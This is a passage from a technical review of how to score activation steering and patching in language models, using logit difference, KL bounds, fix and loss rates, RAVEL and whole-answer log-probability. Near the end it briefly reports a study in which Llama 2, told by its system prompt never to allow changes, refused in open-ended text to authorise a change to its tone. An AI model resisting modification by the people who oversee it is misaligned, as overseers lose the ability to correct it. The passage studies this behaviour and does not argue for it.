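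In the last row, a large KL can come from changes to a few likely tokens or from tiny changes to thousands of unlikely ones. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that this matters when a program must accept or reject a steered token. A rule based on a probability ratio was 78.2% accurate at the best of its three settings and 75.7% at the worst, compared with 74.3% for KL and 74.8% for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The paper attributes the difference to small changes among unlikely tokens, which can add up to a large divergence and cause the program to reject a top token that is still acceptable.

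Very large KL values are still a useful warning. In 30 observations on state capitals, Birardi and Paulo found no successful swap with a KL of 12 nats or more. Of the 19 observations below that level, only 7 were scored as successful, so a lower KL was weak evidence of success. Three of the other 12 were marked as failures only because of scoring errors, such as treating "St. Paul" and "Saint Paul" as different answers. The 12-nat threshold comes from a very small sample and may not suit other models.

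### Where a model recalls a fact

The disagreement between probability and logit difference has been tested most directly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two measurements on 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%. The correct answers' logits were on average 6.85 higher than those of the paired wrong answers, which makes a correct answer roughly 900 times as likely as the wrong one. Most of the remaining probability must therefore have gone to tokens outside the pair.

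The researchers removed the information about the subject in two ways. In token replacement, they swapped the subject for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In the noise method, they added random numbers to the model's representation of the subject. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at one token position and measured how far the model recovered the correct answer.

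An influential earlier study by Meng and colleagues had used noise and probability to argue that models recall facts while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda therefore divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject:

| | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

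With noise, the last token matters more than the middle ones by probability but less by logit difference. With token replacement, both scores give the same order but differ on whether the difference is large. The researchers found the same tendency in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

The shape of softmax probably explains part of the gap. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.001, adding 2 to its log-odds raises its probability by 0.6 percentage points, but adding 4 raises it by 5.1. An effect twice as large in log-odds therefore looks eight times as large in probability, so a score based on probability will tend to exaggerate the effect of the most important location.

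This experiment can't show which score is right, because there is no independent account of how much of GPT-2 XL's computation happens at each of those tokens. It does show that an experimenter who uses a patching plot to choose where to steer could pick a different token depending on the score.

### Harmful components that probability misses

A second experiment by Zhang and Nanda is better for judging the scores, because earlier researchers had identified the important components. In it, GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. A good score should detect two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the right name less likely.

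The researchers replaced the repeated name in 500 prompts, which reduced the right name's average probability to 0.03. They then restored one head at a time and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects in probability, the lower cutoff was −0.027. A probability can't fall below 0, so no head could have an average effect below −0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it wasn't flagged. When they used logit difference instead, they flagged 11.10 and one other head.

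Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the starting probability to 0.0005, and probability then missed both heads. When the researchers changed only the two names in the opening clause, KL divergence also missed both heads. Logit difference detected both heads in every version.

The same floor affects steering towards an unlikely answer. Suppose "Perth" starts with a probability of 0.0005 as the capital of Australia. A vector that lowers its logit by 5 reduces that probability by less than 0.05 percentage points, which looks like no effect. An experimenter comparing candidate vectors could miss that this one pushes strongly in the wrong direction and that reversing its sign might work. Log-probability has no such floor and would fall by about 5, so the problem is with using raw probability, not with scoring the target alone.

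The choice of score mattered less for the strongest components. Probability, KL and logit difference all identified the same two heads at the last token in a small model that completes Python documentation, with both token replacement and noise. The three scores differed mainly for heads with smaller effects.

### A large shift that rarely changes the answer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, compared logit difference with the share of answers that change. They used the same kind of sentence about two names in GPT-2 small and tried to make the model choose the wrong name. Their main score was the fractional logit difference decrease:

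1 − (logit difference after patching) / (logit difference before patching).

This measure is 0% when the patch changes nothing and 100% when it makes the two names equally likely. Before patching, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so the right name was around 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The table also gives interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

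| What the researchers patched | Fractional decrease | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that can't | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
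| Its part that they don't read | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Direction computed from a gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its part that they don't read | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional decrease because several components often contribute to the same answer. They argue that a direction that consistently removes about half of the model's preference is important, even if it almost never changes the prediction by itself. Three such directions together would change it reliably.

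Whenever one patch has a higher interchange accuracy than another, it also has a higher fractional decrease. The two scores differ mainly in how well they distinguish weak patches. Patches with fractional decreases from −8% to 13.9% all have interchange accuracies between 0.0% and 0.4%, so a researcher relying on interchange accuracy alone would learn very little about them.

The fractional decrease is less informative about how often the answer changes. Makelov and colleagues take a value above 100% to mean that the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name more often than not. But the value is an average, and a few very large shifts can push it above 100% even if the model still prefers the right name in most cases. Two patches in the table have values above 100% but changed fewer than half of the predictions. A third token could also have come first in some of those cases.

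The trained direction in the feed-forward layer also shows that a large effect on the logits doesn't reveal how the model normally works. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the layer apparently contributes little to the wrong one. The direction worked by activating a normally dormant pathway. Its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. The fractional decrease correctly measured what the patch did, but it would be misleading as evidence of where the model stores the information.

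The same paper uses other scores for facts. It reports the share of successful patches when testing whether a patch makes GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It compares weight edits with changes to activations using a rescaled probability of the false answer, (q − p) / (1 − p), which reaches 1 when the model is certain of that answer. Edit A would score 0.60 on this second score.

### Finding a cause or confirming a result

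The argument for the fractional decrease depends on other components supplying the rest of the effect. This argument is reasonable when a researcher wants to know which parts of a model contribute to an answer. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a chosen steering vector works, because nothing else will supply the rest. A vector that removes 46.7% of the model's preference but changes 4.2% of its answers has failed on nearly every prompt at that strength.

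A continuous score based on logits is the better choice for locating causes, and probability is a poor substitute when the target starts near 0. Top-1 accuracy is the measurement to believe when confirming that the model gives the intended one-token answer under greedy decoding, even if the logit difference is large. If the logit difference rises a lot but accuracy is low, the vector is worth developing further, provided that the margin is rising too. If only the logit difference is rising, more strength may just help another wrong answer, as it did under Edit B.

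The evidence for logit difference is narrower than one might expect from three papers, all of which Nanda co-wrote. The experiments by Zhang and Nanda used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the table from Makelov and colleagues covers one task on GPT-2 small. Both sets of results also come from patching, which inserts activations from real prompts, whereas a strong steering vector can produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

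No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated the comparison between probability and logit difference on a newer model. Birardi and Paulo come closest on factual answers, since they report several scores for the same interventions, but they don't compare probability with logit difference.

Recent papers differ in what they report. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) still defines its effects by the probability of the expected answer, following Meng and colleagues. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which patches Qwen3-4B on 160 pairs of prompts, reports the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer. Reporting both can show when the difference grew only because the wrong answer became less likely. *Test, then Route* reports how often the answer flips and what fraction of the logit difference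 a patch recovers. Together, these measurements cover both finding causes and confirming results.

Sometimes the choice of score makes little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the components that make a model follow instructions, and found nearly the same attention heads and neurons with KL divergence as with the similarity between internal activations. Neither score uses a target answer, though, so their agreement is weak evidence that probability and logit difference would agree on a recalled fact.

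## Whether steering loses answers that were already correct

A vector can bring the target to rank 1 on the steered prompt and still make the model worse overall, if it turns right answers to other prompts into wrong ones. Comparing the model's accuracy on a set of other prompts with and without the vector shows only the difference between answers gained and answers lost. Accuracy can therefore stay level or even rise while many right answers become wrong.

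### Counting fixed and lost answers

Suppose an experimenter runs a model on 1,000 factual prompts, first without a vector and then with it, and sorts the prompts by both results:

| | Right after steering | Wrong after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before steering | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong before steering | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, but 60 of the 600 right answers have gone. Two rates describe this better than the accuracy does:

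fix rate = (wrong answers that became right) / (all answers that were wrong) = 80 / 400 = 20%

loss rate = (right answers that became wrong) / (all answers that were right) = 60 / 600 = 10%.

A vector that fixed 20 answers and lost none would also raise accuracy by 2 points, but someone who already relies on the model for the facts it knows would much prefer that vector.

The change in accuracy also depends on how many of the tested facts the model knew to begin with. If a is the starting accuracy, F the fix rate and L the loss rate, then

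change in accuracy = (1 − a)F − aL.

If steering corrects 20% of wrong answers (F) and loses 10% of correct ones (L), accuracy rises by 11 points from a starting accuracy of 30%, rises by 2 points from 60%, and falls by 7 points from 90%. An experimenter who tests mostly difficult facts could therefore report a large improvement for a vector that would lower accuracy on easy ones.

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two sets of results on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts whose result changed, and tests whether fixes and losses are equally likely:

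(80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 2.86, which gives p ≈ 0.09.

The change in accuracy isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't mean the answers stayed the same. With 80 fixes and 80 losses, the statistic would be 0, although the model would have lost more answers. The vector with 20 fixes and no losses has the same 2-point gain, but its statistic is 20 and its p-value is below 0.00001.

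Under greedy decoding, the unsteered model gives the same answer every time, so each loss in the table is an effect of the vector. With sampling, some answers change between runs even without steering. If the model answers every prompt correctly with probability 0.9, about 10% of the right answers in one unsteered run will be wrong in the next. The experimenter should therefore compare the loss rate under steering with the loss rate between two unsteered runs.

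Small test sets can miss losses too. If a steered model keeps all 50 answers that were correct before steering, the true loss rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no losses in 50 prompts.

Many papers report only the accuracy before an intervention, a, and after it, a′. The share of all prompts with a lost answer is then at least a − a′ and at most the smaller of a and 1 − a′. In the example, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 62% is consistent with any loss rate from 0 to 63%. Publishing the paired counts requires no further runs, because the experimenter has already tested both models on every prompt.

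### What a small KL rules out

If the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions is small enough, steering cannot have replaced a correct top answer, even if nobody has checked which answers are right. Suppose an unsteered model completes "The capital of New Zealand is" with "Wellington" at 0.6 and "Auckland" at 0.2. For another token to overtake "Wellington", the drop in "Wellington" plus the rise in the other token must total at least 0.4, so at least one of them must move by 0.2 or more. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can move by more than √(KL / 2), so changing the top answer here requires a KL of at least 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 nats.

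More generally, if the top two probabilities differ by g, the top token can't change while

KL < g² / 2.

This holds for both directions of KL. The threshold of 0.08 nats is slightly conservative. When the unsteered distribution is the first argument, the smallest change that makes the two cities equally likely sets both probabilities to 0.4 and leaves all others unchanged, which gives a KL of 0.105 nats.

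| Lead of the top token (g) | KL below which it can't change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The converse fails, since swapping two nearly tied tokens takes very little KL. If the top two have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, the swap gives

(0.41 − 0.39) × log(0.41 / 0.39) ≈ 0.001 nats.

A small average KL therefore doesn't guarantee that the model kept its correct answers. If every prompt in a test set were a near tie like this one, steering could lose all of them at an average KL of 0.001. The average does limit how many confident answers steering can lose. Steering can lose answers with a lead of g or more on at most a fraction (average KL) / (g² / 2) of the prompts. At an average of 0.001 nats, for example, it can lose answers with a lead of at least 0.4 on at most 1.25% of the prompts.

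An experimenter who has both distributions can check whether the top token changed, so the bound is mainly useful to readers of papers that report only KL. It also suggests that a test set made up only of answers the model was very sure of will understate the losses.

### Side effects that a different prompt revealed

Early work on knowledge editing shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) starts from CounterFact, the dataset whose efficacy score compares an edit's new answer with the old one. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to edit into a model, each with neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the old, true answer. For example, one edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. Its neighbourhood prompts are about the native language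 of Montesquieu and other French speakers, and the model should still answer French.

Two existing scores compare the probabilities of the true answer and the edit's new answer on these prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts on which the true answer is more probable, and the neighbourhood magnitude is the average difference between the two probabilities. Neither measures changes in the probability of other tokens, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added neighbourhood KL, the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token distributions, with the unedited model's distribution first.

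They also changed the prompts, because they had noticed that mentioning the edited subject could cause errors about other subjects. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, GPT-2-medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text had already mentioned the Louvre. Their dataset, CounterFact+, therefore puts the edit before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

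They tested three methods on GPT-J. ROME changes one feed-forward layer, MEMIT spreads the change over several, and FT-L fine-tunes a single layer while limiting how much each weight can change. The last two columns below give the lowest loss rate consistent with the scores, using the bound calculated from accuracy before and after an intervention. Here, an answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the edit's new answer.

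| | Score, original prompts | Score, edit in front | Magnitude, original prompts | Magnitude, edit in front | Least loss rate, original prompts | Least loss rate, edit in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.11 | – | – |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 5% | 14% |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 5% | 48% |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 1% | 37% |

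On the original prompts, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L all appear nearly harmless, and MEMIT appears best. When the edited fact is stated before each prompt, ROME loses at least 48% of the answers that the unedited model gets right on the same prompts, and FT-L performs best. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the same reversal on GPT-2 XL.

The extra sentence alone lowered the unedited model's score from 0.83 to 0.63, possibly because models tend to repeat recent words. Comparing ROME's 0.33 with its earlier 0.79 would therefore attribute part of the sentence's effect to the edit. The fair comparison is with the unedited model's 0.63, which is still 0.30 higher.

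Neighbourhood KL avoids this problem because it compares the two models on the same prompt. The KL rises about fivefold for ROME, about elevenfold for MEMIT and by about 60% for FT-L when the edit comes first. But the published values are extremely small. ROME's is 0.000018 on the harder prompts, which suggests that the edit changed almost nothing.

By Pinsker's inequality, this value can't be the KL as the paper defines it. ROME's magnitude on those prompts is 0.23 below the unedited model's, so the fall in the true answer's probability and the rise in the new answer's must add up to at least 0.23 on average. That requires an average KL of at least 2 × 0.115² ≈ 0.026 nats, more than 1,400 times the published figure. Most likely, the software averaged the terms over the vocabulary instead of summing them, which is a common default. With about 50,000 tokens, ROME's figure would then correspond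 to roughly 0.9 nats. Comparisons between the methods still hold, because the same factor applies to all of them, but these values shouldn't be compared with KL values from other papers.

### Tests on steered models

A weight edit may have little effect on prompts that don't mention its subject. A steering vector that is left on applies to every prompt, so plain neighbourhood prompts, which don't mention the subject, are probably a harder test for steering than for weight edits.

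Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector had a negligible effect on general-knowledge prompts such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the expected answer is "water". But they compared two averages, so newly correct answers could offset lost ones. If the model were right on 20% of the prompts both with and without the vector, it could in principle have lost all its original correct answers and gained as many others. That is very unlikely with a mild vector, but the averages don't show how many answers changed.

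The same paper contains an example of a lost fact, presented as a demonstration of steering and not as a side effect. Without steering, GPT-2-XL completed "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii". The researchers then added a vector made from the phrase "Bush did 9/11 because", and the model continued with "a secret CIA prison". The phrase mentions neither Obama nor birthplaces, so a test for lost answers should include facts that don't resemble the text used to make the vector. This is only one example, and the researchers picked the most compelling of three completions for each vector they showed.

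A vector built for a single fact did not work reliably across models. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". With the resulting vector, GPT-2-XL's output had visitors going to the Vatican instead of Paris, but Llama-13B's output was still "paris". The paper doesn't report how either vector affected the models' answers about where other landmarks are.

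Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, did count answers in pairs. They trained a small model, with 3 million parameters, on an arithmetic game in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. It solved about 71% of the test problems. They then looked for vectors that would make its answers correct more often, and compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same problem. These are three of their results on 256 problems:

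| Steering vector, added at attention heads | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of correct runs minus mean of incorrect runs | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Trained directly to make correct answers more likely | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Weights of a correctness probe, at all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The first two vectors had net changes close to zero, but the first changed nine results, nearly half of them for the worse. None of the three vectors' net changes is statistically distinguishable from chance. Even for the probe vector, an exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.34. If the model got 71% of these 256 problems right without steering, as in the larger test, seven losses would be about 4% of its correct answers.

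In other experiments on 512 problems, Nwadike and colleagues added the vector once before the first calculation, before every calculation, or at further points as well. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly from right to wrong. None of these experiments tested factual recall. The model had learned only arithmetic, and each answer took a series of calculations, so its loss rates are weak evidence of what would happen to stored facts. The same counting method can be applied directly to factual answers.

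A common alternative is to measure the general quality of the text. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built vectors that replace one word with a related one, such as "treasury" with "bank". They tested these vectors on sentence openings that call for the target word, the related word, or an unrelated word such as "clinic". They defined damage as the average rise on the unrelated openings in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is per token. On Llama-3.1-8B the rise was only 0.08.

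Perplexity is a poor substitute for measuring how often steering loses correct answers. "The capital of New Zealand is Canberra" is fluent, and one wrong word might barely affect average perplexity. Losses are likely to be most common on prompts where the correct word is related to the one steering promotes. In *AutoLexSteer*, changing the ending of "The government moved public reserves to the" from "treasury" to "bank" counts as a success. With capital cities, the equivalent change would replace "Wellington" with "Canberra" and count as a lost answer.

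### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

Steering the answer to one question about a city can also change the answers to other questions about it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 3,552 cities that have six attributes each (country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent), along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

The procedure closely resembles activation patching. For example, researchers first use a method to identify the part of the model's activations that seems to encode a city's continent. They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that part with the values it takes for Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement on the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

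This gives two scores for an attribute A:

Cause(A) = the share of prompts about A on which the model gives the other city's value

Iso(A) = the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the model keeps the right value, averaged over those attributes.

The tests mostly use facts that the model already gets right, so 1 − Iso is close to the rate at which steering loses correct answers. Cause is the rate at which steering succeeds in producing a deliberately false answer. The overall Disentangle score is the average of Iso and Cause.

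On Llama 2 (7B), replacing a larger part of the activations generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. When one version of the strongest method was trained only for Cause, changing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training for both scores together greatly reduced such changes and gave the best overall results, with Disentangle scores of 60.1% on cities and other entities not seen in training and 65.6% on unseen prompts.

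The choice of layer also made a large difference. For a city's country, this two-goal version already had a fairly high Cause at layer 8, where Iso was only 0.5. At layer 16, Iso rose to 0.8, so the share of other answers that went wrong fell from about a half to about a fifth. An experimenter who chose the layer only by success on the intended answer could easily have stopped at layer 8.

The Disentangle score, which is the average of Cause and Iso, can mislead in the same way as net accuracy. If every tested fact starts out right, an intervention that does nothing has an Iso of 1 and a Cause near 0, so it scores about 50%. An intervention that always changes the requested attribute but makes all the others wrong also scores 50%. A score of 60% can come from a Cause of 0.2 with no losses or from a Cause of 1 with 80% of the other answers lost, so readers need both scores.

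All five methods that used labelled examples had trouble changing a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without also changing its longitude, but they could separate language from continent. Huang and colleagues suggest that ripple effects between closely linked attributes may be unavoidable.

Some of these changes may not be errors. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, and its residents might well speak Japanese. The experimenter therefore has to decide before the test which answers should change with the new fact and which should stay the same. This is easy for a vector that corrects the capital of Australia, because the country's language, currency and continent don't depend on which city is the capital.

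Researchers still use RAVEL, mostly to compare ways of finding meaningful parts of a model's activations. *C²R* (2026) uses the average of the Cause and Iso scores to judge sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tries to change the language Llama-3.1-8B associates with a city without affecting the city's other five attributes. In training, it samples prompts about language five times as often as prompts about the rest, which gives Cause priority over Iso.

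*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tests continent, country and language with pairs of prompts, half of which ask about the attribute under intervention. Overall accuracy on such a test again averages success and retention, so an intervention with no effect would get about half the pairs right.

The names of the scores aren't consistent either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), "disentangle" is the score for leaving the other attribute alone and "isolation" is the combined score, which reverses the original usage. That paper also notes that the version of RAVEL in a popular collection of tests has entities and prompts specific to Gemma-2-2B. Anyone testing another model would first need to find out which facts that model gets right.

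### Which prompts to test

Each of these tests covers only some of the answers that a vector could damage. For a vector meant to make a model answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, a reasonable set would have four groups:

| Group | Example | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "Australia's seat of government is the city of" | The model answers "Canberra" | The vector depends on the wording of one prompt |
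| Same relation, other subjects | "The capital of New Zealand is" | The answer stays "Wellington" | The vector promotes "Canberra", or capitals in general, regardless of the country |
| Same subject, other relations | "The currency of Australia is the" | The answer stays "dollar" | The vector disturbs what the model recalls about Australia |
| Unrelated facts | "The chemical symbol for gold is" | The answer stays "Au" | The vector damages recall generally |

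Paraphrases of a question can reveal losses as well as successes, because the model may have answered some of them correctly before steering. If the target is deliberately false, such as "Perth" for the capital of Australia, the answers to the paraphrases should change too, and the experimenter shouldn't count those changes as losses.

CounterFact's rule for choosing neighbours doesn't work for capitals. It selects other subjects with the same true answer, and no other country has Canberra as its capital. The experimenter has to use countries with different capitals, perhaps starting with those that people often mention alongside Australia. If the vector is meant to push the model away from "Canberra", it would also help to test prompts that don't ask about capitals but have the same answer, such as one asking where the Australian National University is.

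The prompts in the last three groups need to be ones that the unsteered model already answers correctly, because otherwise there is no correct answer for steering to lose. Putting "The capital of Australia is Canberra." before some of these prompts, in the style of CounterFact+, could reveal losses that don't appear with the prompts alone, as long as the unsteered model is given the same text.

When steering makes a correct answer wrong, the new answer helps to identify the cause. If "Wellington" becomes "Canberra", the vector is promoting its target on a prompt where it doesn't belong. If it becomes "Auckland" or "the", the vector has probably done more general damage. CounterFact's neighbourhood score can detect only the first kind of error.

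Researchers should report the loss rate separately for each group. Suppose a test set has 900 unrelated facts, of which the vector loses 9, and 100 other capitals, of which it loses 60. The pooled loss rate is only 6.9%, even though the vector loses 60% of the answers closest to the one it was supposed to correct.

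## Whether next-token measurements predict the written answer

One reason to judge steering only by what the model writes is that a user who asks for the capital of Australia never sees the token probabilities. Birardi and Paulo's state-capital swaps give another reason, because the target nearly always became more probable than the original answer but appeared in fewer than a third of the texts. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that researchers should test a steering vector in the setting where people will use it, which usually means open-ended text.

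The advantages of next-token scores are mostly practical. One run of the model on a prompt gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and nobody has to judge whether a text counts as correct. Sampled text gives a noisier measurement. If a model gives the right answer half the time, about a third of all sets of ten samples will contain either three or fewer right answers or seven or more.

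A single generated text can also fail to show the effect of steering. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked if it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, so the vector seemed to have failed. But where the model wrote "latter", that word and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. The researchers sampled from the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9, so the model would choose a short-sighted word about 59% of the time. Without the vector, none of its ten most likely tokens was short-sighted.

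### Where the first token misleads

The probability of a first token can be computed exactly, but the first token may not identify the answer. Suppose an experimenter wants a model to name San José as the capital of Costa Rica, and the tokenizer splits the name into "San" and "José". The model gives "San" a probability of 0.80 and its nearest competitor 0.10, so the target's first token has rank 1 and a margin of about 2.1. After "San", however, the model gives "Salvador" a probability of 0.65 and "José" 0.30, so greedy decoding writes "San Salvador", the capital of El Salvador. The pairwise difference between the two cities is 0 at the first token whatever the steering vector does, because both names start with the same token.

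Spelling and spacing cause a different error. Many tokenizers use separate tokens for "Canberra" with and without a leading space, and changing the capitalisation may change the first token too. The version the model uses depends on how the prompt ends. An experimenter who looks up the wrong one can record a probability near 0 for an answer that the model writes every time.

A leading "the" can make the margin negative before a correct answer, and it also distorts the target's rank and probability. Suppose the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "the" at 0.50, "Canberra" at 0.30 and "Sydney" at 0.15, and that after "the" it continues with "city of Canberra" 80% of the time. "Canberra" has rank 2, but at least 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 70% of samples name the right city. If a vector moves 0.40 of the probability from "the" to "Canberra", the target's probability rises from 0.30 to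 0.70, but the share of right answers rises only from 70% to 78%, because most of the completions that began with "the" already named Canberra.

### Scoring every accepted answer

A score for the whole answer solves the San José problem. The model's probability for a string of tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(a(k) | prompt, a(1), …, a(k − 1)),

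where a(k) is the answer's k-th token. "San José" gets log 0.80 + log 0.30 = −1.43, a probability of 0.24. "San Salvador" gets −0.65, a probability of 0.52. One run on the prompt plus the answer gives every term in the sum.

As with single tokens, the experimenter can add the probabilities of several accepted strings, but only if none of them is the beginning of another. "Washington" and "Washington, D.C." can't both be on the list, because every text that starts with the second also starts with the first. Listing only "Washington" would also count "Washington State". Ending each string with the token that ends the answer, such as a full stop, separates the three. The total is still a lower bound on the share of right answers, because no list covers every phrasing.

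Some answers are harder to classify because they are broader or narrower than the expected one. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives a judge model rules for these cases. If the listed answer is "Christianity", the judge accepts "Catholicism" when that is true of the person. It also accepts "Islam" when the listed answer is "Sunni Islam", but rejects a broader answer to a question about a capital or a country.

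Summed log-probability favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens is a common correction, but it can reverse the order of two answers. For example, Sri Lanka's official capital is Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, but many people would answer "Colombo". If the official name has eight tokens, the first might have a probability of 0.20 and the other seven 0.98 each, since little else could follow. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.17, but the geometric mean per token is about 0.80. If "Colombo" is a single token with a probability of 0.60, it ranks first on the summed score and second after the division.

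| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo | 1 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte | 8 | 0.17 | −1.75 | −0.22 |

The average is higher for the official name, although the model writes "Colombo" more than three times as often. The sum better predicts what the model will write. It tends to be higher for short answers, but this matters less when an experimenter compares the same string with and without steering, because the number of tokens doesn't change.

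Some of the other measurements are harder to extend to whole answers. KL extends easily, because the KL between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the KL values at each step, with the texts drawn from the first distribution. A margin requires the most probable wrong answer, and the experimenter has to sample to find candidates because they can't list every wrong string. An exact rank would require comparing the target with every possible text.

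Greedy decoding may not write the most probable answer. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, use it partly because it keeps to the most probable path through names with several tokens, but it picks the most probable token at each step without comparing the probabilities of whole names. If "San" has a probability of 0.45, split almost evenly between "San José" and "San Salvador", greedy decoding writes one of those two names, although "Managua", at 0.40, is more probable than either.

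### What happens when the model is given part of the answer

To score a whole string, the experimenter gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step and checks its prediction for the next one. This is harmless for the sum of log-probabilities, which includes the low probability of a difficult first token, but misleading when the experimenter counts correct tokens instead. For Sri Lanka's official capital, the model ranks "Colombo" above the correct first token but ranks each of the other seven correct tokens first. Token accuracy is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%, even though greedy decoding writes "Colombo".

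The unsteered model would also score 87.5% if it could already complete the name after "Sri". A high score could therefore reflect that ability alone, with no contribution from the vector.

A stricter count avoids this by requiring every token of the answer to rank first when the model is given the correct tokens before it. If they all do, greedy decoding writes the whole answer. *ConceptFormer* uses the worst rank among an answer's tokens, which is therefore a sound test at k = 1 and takes a single run of the model.

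### From multiple choice to open-ended text

Many tests of steering use multiple-choice questions, where one token such as "A" or "B" stands for the whole answer. Pres and colleagues applied a vector meant to make Llama 2 7B Chat corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. The system prompt told the model never to allow changes. When the researchers asked it to authorise a more formal tone and offered "yes" and "no" as options, it chose "yes". When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

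This is one prompt with one sampled reply in each format, so it shows that the two formats can disagree but not how often they do. It still matters for factual questions, because a vector may help a model choose Canberra from a list of two cities without helping it produce the name when the prompt lists no cities.

To replace multiple choice, Pres and colleagues proposed a test based on the likelihood of whole replies. Each question comes with two replies written in advance, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows the opposite. The researchers measure the log-likelihood of both with and without steering, put the values on a common scale, and average the changes over the cases where the unsteered model was furthest from the wanted behaviour. They used 50 prompts for each set of replies. These are results for the hardest quarter of the cases:

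| Vector | Rise in wanted replies | Fall in unwanted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, for corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, for myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The two columns are worth reporting separately because the myopia vector made both kinds of reply less likely, with a larger drop for the unwanted ones. A score based only on the gap between them would have improved by 0.03, even though the wanted replies became less likely. The pairwise difference between two tokens can show the same false success.

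Pres and colleagues' method doesn't evaluate text written by the steered model, although they argue for testing in open-ended settings. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that Llama might not produce text like them. The method therefore applies the whole-answer score to longer text, and researchers must still choose the competing answers in advance.

### False statements later in the text

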